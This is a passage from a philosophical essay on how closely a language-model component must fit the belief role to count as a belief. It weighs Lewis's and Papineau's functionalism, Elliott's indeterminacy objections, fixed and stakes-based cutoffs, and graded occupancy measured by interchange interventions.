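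It is indeterminate whether a role is occupied when the only candidate fits the definite part of the role but not the unsettled part. Papineau's example is belief. Some philosophers have argued that the brain works like a connectionist network, and that no state in such a network has the internal causal structure people ascribe to beliefs. Papineau doubts this, but if it were true, and if it were unsettled whether beliefs need that structure, it would be indeterminate whether there are any beliefs.

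A language model could easily produce a case of this kind. Suppose a component responds to weather reports, guides packing and supports inferences about pavements, but has no effect on the model's answer when someone asks what it believes about the weather. If it is unsettled whether a believer must be able to report her beliefs, it is also unsettled whether this component is a belief, and further swaps would not settle the question.

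When something fits a role only partly, Papineau thinks people have to decide whether to use the word for it, and that usually nothing makes one decision right. Scientists once thought that electricity and caloric, the supposed substance of heat, were both fluids that flow between bodies. Neither turned out to be a fluid, yet scientists kept the word "electricity" and gave up "caloric". He suspects this depended on whether the theorists wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. Two researchers could likewise agree on everything a network component does, while one calls it a belief and the other invents a new term.

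Before deciding, one could find out which clauses people treat as essential. Papineau suggests asking them what they would conclude if nothing satisfied a given assumption. The assumption is part of the definition if they would say that there are no beliefs, but not if they would say that beliefs exist and are different from what they had thought.

He also suggests a score that gives more weight to more central clauses. As an invented example, suppose responding to evidence and guiding action are worth 3 points each, supporting inference is worth 2, and being reportable and lasting over time are worth 1 each. A component that lacks only the connection to action satisfies four of the five clauses but gets 7 points out of 10. One that is neither reportable nor lasting satisfies only three clauses but gets 8 points. If the bar is 7.5, a component must both respond to evidence and guide action,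 because without either one it can get at most 7 points.

Lewis considers what would follow if common-sense psychology included the principle that nobody believes she is in pain unless she is, and if that principle were too important for a near-realization to violate. Anyone whose states violated it would then have no mental states, because mental terms stand or fall together. Lewis neither accepts nor rejects these suppositions. He is firmer about colour, and holds that a theory on which colours disappear when the lights go out would not be a theory of colours. But he concedes that folk theories are tacit, so there is "no sharp way to tell" which parts are not negotiable.

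On this account, the terms "belief" and "desire" either both apply to a model or neither does, so a component that passed 95% of the tests for belief would not be a belief if nothing in the model came near enough to being a desire. Conversely, Elliott observes that the best overall assignment of roles may include a state that fits its own role poorly when considered alone.

### Two components that fit equally well

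Suppose two components of a language model both carry the forecast, and both pass 90% of the tests. Under the 1972 rule, "the belief component" then refers to nothing. Lewis softens this rule in *Reduction of Mind*. Following the philosopher Hartry Field, he leans towards treating the name of a doubly occupied role as ambiguous rather than empty, so "the moon of Mars" would refer ambiguously to Phobos and Deimos.

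Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, says that if several interpretations of a person tie for best, the person's attitudes are indeterminate wherever the interpretations conflict. We may credit the person only with the attitudes on which the interpretations agree or, "more daringly", with all the attitudes that any of them assigns.

This makes redundancy a much weaker objection to the claim that a network has beliefs. In the invented network with two paths to its answer, both components carry the same fact on every ordinary input, so interpretations based on either one would attribute the same belief and differ only about where it is located. The interpretations conflict only when an experimenter changes one component and not the other. The network would then have no belief about the fact on the cautious reading, and contradictory beliefs on the daring one.

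Ties between overlapping components are common and less interesting. If one direction in a layer's activations carries the forecast, a larger subspace that contains it will often score the same, because the extra directions don't affect the answer. Preferring the smallest component would remove these ties, but the requirement of a unique nearest realization doesn't include that preference.

### What is typical in a population

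A state can also fill a role well in a kind of thing but not in every individual of that kind. Lewis compares a person with a Texas Instruments calculator. In that model, a certain hardware state stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. If the state doesn't have its usual effects in one defective unit, Lewis holds that the unit still has 6099241494 in the register, because that state stores the number in calculators of its kind. Likewise, a man might desire fame even though the state he is in doesn't have its usual causes and effects.

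A language model's population is hard to identify. Copies of one model have identical weights, so none is defective in this way. Models trained separately usually arrange their activations differently, so a state of one has no obvious counterpart in another. Lewis allows that people might differ this much inside, in which case the relevant kind would contain only one person and the ways he might have been. The closest equivalent for a language model is the set of all its possible runs. If a component's "rain" value has odd causes or effects in a few of these runs, the model would still believe during those runs that it will rain.

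Elliott argues that this appeal to what is typical leaves individual cases indeterminate. He imagines six mice that each have five neurons, of types a and b. Three have mostly a-type neurons and behave in an a-like way, and the other three have mostly b-type neurons and behave in a b-like way. Suppose a role counts as filled if each group contains no more than one exception. Then we can swap any mouse in the first group with any mouse in the second, and both roles still count as perfectly filled. So for every mouse, it is indeterminate whether it is in mental state A or B, even though it seems obvious which mice are in which state.

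One exchange makes even less difference in a large population. The populations Elliott considers are very large because Lewis includes how people would be in similar possible circumstances. Elliott concludes that, on this definition, almost anyone could count as having any consistent set of beliefs and desires. He regards this as a flaw in the wording of the theory rather than a reason to give it up.

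The same problem affects swaps. A component might pass all 1,000,000 swaps among 1,000 weather reports on the question about wet pavements. A second high-level model that differs only in counting rainy report 17 as dry would fail only the 1,000 swaps in which report 17 is the source, so its IIA would be 99.9%. If a few exceptions don't matter, both models fit, and it is indeterminate what the language model believes after reading report 17. The same construction works for every other report.

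One of the two repairs Elliott considers is to prefer the interpretation with the fewest exceptions, as researchers do when they choose the hypothesis with the highest interchange intervention accuracy. But this rules out exceptions that the theory was supposed to allow, such as false beliefs. These no longer count as exceptions once the high-level model includes them.

The other repair is to prefer more natural states. "Having mostly a-type neurons" seems more natural than a list of mice, and a linear subspace chosen on other reports seems more natural than a map with an exception for report 17. Elliott sees two problems with this. Brains can rewire themselves after an injury, so there may be no natural state that plays the same role in everyone. Naturalness may also only reflect how someone chooses to describe the states, and nobody has a workable account of it as objective. He suggests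 trading off naturalness against exceptions, but that leaves open how much weight to give each.

### A fixed cutoff

The simplest threshold would be a single number, such as 95%, that applies to every component. Lewis and Papineau both leave the boundary vague, and the theory of approximate abstraction doesn't fix a value for its cutoff η, so the argument for a fixed number given here is a reconstruction. The argument is strongest if the number is based on measurements of people. Researchers could measure how often human beliefs have the effects described in each clause of the role, and require a component to have them at least as often. This would explain why a perfect fit is unnecessary, and researchers could set the standard before seeing any results.

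However, people probably satisfy some clauses more reliably than others, so this approach sets a separate cutoff for each clause. A single cutoff for the pooled score would treat components A and B alike. That cutoff would also depend on the measure, since the same hypothesis about the two-path network scored 100% on one measure and 60% on another.

A sharp cutoff also doesn't match how names work. Early chemists called one gas "dephlogisticated air" because they thought it lacked phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape in burning. Lewis thinks it is indeterminate whether the name refers to oxygen or to nothing. Researchers can still use a cutoff as a reporting convention, as long as nobody concludes that a component at 95% differs in kind from one at 94.9%.

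### The best candidate above a floor

The rule in Lewis's 1972 paper is one version of this answer, and Papineau's weighted score is another, since it requires a "reasonably high" total that only one candidate reaches. The main advantage of this answer is that comparing candidates can identify an occupant when an absolute score cannot. The listeners accept that Y is Peacock, even though the time is wrong, because nobody else comes close. A component that passes 80% of tests when no rival passes more than 30% is a clearer candidate for the role than one that passes 95% when an unrelated component passes 94%.

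The answer depends on which rivals were tested, though, and a better candidate may lie in a layer that nobody searched. Distinguishing candidates with similar scores also takes a lot of data. If two components have true scores of 91% and 90%, a researcher needs about 6,600 independent swaps for each to estimate the difference with a 95% margin of error of one percentage point.

Researchers have to compare how well a component fits different roles, as well as how well different components fit the same role. The decision component in the umbrella task could be the best available candidate for belief and still fit the role of intention better. Elliott describes an older problem of the same kind. If one set of beliefs and desires explains someone's behaviour, a different set of beliefs with compensating desires may explain it equally well. A traveller who packs an umbrella may expect rain and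 want to keep dry, or expect sun and want shade.

Without a minimum score, every network would count as having a belief component, since some component always scores highest. Whether a network has one therefore depends largely on where the minimum is set, and both versions leave that vague. A separate minimum for each essential clause would at least exclude a component that does well on everything else but has no connection to action.

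### A cutoff that varies with the stakes

Geiger and colleagues' remark that an interpretation may have to be perfect where safety is at stake suggests a cutoff that depends on the cost of error. They were discussing causal abstraction, so its extension to belief is a reconstruction. Suppose someone gains B by relying on a component's value when it correctly indicates what the model will do, and loses C when it doesn't. If p is the probability that it is correct, relying on it pays on average when

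p > C / (B + C)

If an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, p has to exceed 90%, and if it does 99 times as much, p has to exceed 99%.

But the formula determines when to rely on a component, not whether the component is a belief. If it determined both, the same component in the same model would be a belief in a holiday planner but not in a hospital, even though its causes and effects hadn't changed. A functional definition depends only on those causes and effects, not on the stakes for the person using the model.

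A more modest version, on which the stakes matter only in borderline cases, survives this objection. Lewis holds that people have never decided exactly how closely a state must fit a role to deserve the name. If usage leaves it open whether a component that scores between 80% and 95% is a belief, speakers could reasonably be stricter within that range when more is at stake. Outside that range, the stakes would affect what people should do but not whether the component counts as a belief.

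### Degrees of occupancy without a cutoff

Herrmann and Levinstein defend a graded answer, in which a representation can meet each of their four conditions to a greater or lesser degree. They judge how belief-like a representation is by how fully it fills the role of a belief inside the model and how useful it is to the people interpreting the model.

Reporting degrees of fit avoids an arbitrary line and keeps information that a verdict of "belief" or "not a belief" would lose. Lewis points out that when it is vague whether a simple description applies to someone, a subtler one usually applies definitely. For example, it may be indeterminate whether you love someone, but definite that you are in a certain equivocal state of mind. Similarly, researchers can state exactly which clauses a component satisfies, and how often, even if nobody can say whether it is a belief.

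How fully a component occupies the belief role is separate from the degree of confidence it represents. For example, a component might play only half of the belief role while carrying the information that rain is 99% likely.

The main difficulty is that there may be no single degree to report. If one representation is very accurate but rarely used, and another is often used but inaccurate, neither is more belief-like until someone decides how much each condition counts, so Papineau's weights are needed again. If usefulness to interpreters is one of the conditions, better tools could also make a representation more belief-like without any change in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this for uniformity, but it is less attractive to someone who thinks that what a model believes depends only on the model.

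Some questions also need a yes-or-no answer. For example, whether a model lied depends on whether it believed what it told someone. A graded measure can show that the evidence for an accusation is weak, but anyone deciding whether to make the accusation still needs a threshold.

### Why no score might be enough

Finally, it may be that every score leaves out part of the role, because belief also depends on a state's history, its surroundings or the breadth of its use. Philosophers have defended parts of this view in print, but the conclusion that no score could suffice is a reconstruction from those parts. The arguments from history, surroundings and breadth of use differ greatly in strength.

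Some descriptions of a belief depend on the believer's surroundings. Lewis discusses Pierre, who has heard of a pretty city called "Londres". Pierre counts as believing that London is pretty only because the city he heard about was London. If it had been Bristol, he would have believed that Bristol was pretty, with no difference inside his head. Similarly, no swap inside a model could reveal which city its information came from. But Lewis also recognizes a narrower kind of belief, which governs behaviour and is determined by brain states and their causal roles. Pierre has the same narrow belief in both cases, so his example limits what a score can establish about a belief's subject matter, but not what it can establish about whether the state is a belief.

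A more serious problem for scores is that whether a state counts as a belief may depend on the network's history. Hofweber and colleagues tie belief to the standard that training gives a model, and two networks with identical weights could have been trained differently. Elliott mentions a related option as a way out of his own problem, which is that a state might occupy a role if playing that role is its function, whether or not it usually succeeds. A failing heart, for example, still has the function of pumping blood. If functions depend on history, no test of the finished network can establish them. Lewis makes the smaller concession that what makes a state a belief "is not entirely intrinsic" to the person who has it, but only because it depends partly on what the state does in others of the same kind. Researchers could test that by running swaps in those others.

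A role's breadth is a reason to doubt a component's score only if the test was narrow. If a role covers 100 topics and a component works perfectly on weather, cities and numbers but on nothing else, it scores 100% on a test of those three topics and 3% on a test that weights all 100 equally. Researchers can test more topics, though they will never test every one. They can also test whether a belief lasts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must be stable over time, but suggest that new information in a conversation shouldn't usually make the model drop unrelated beliefs. An experimenter could swap in a belief about the weather, continue the conversation on another subject, and later ask whether to take an umbrella.
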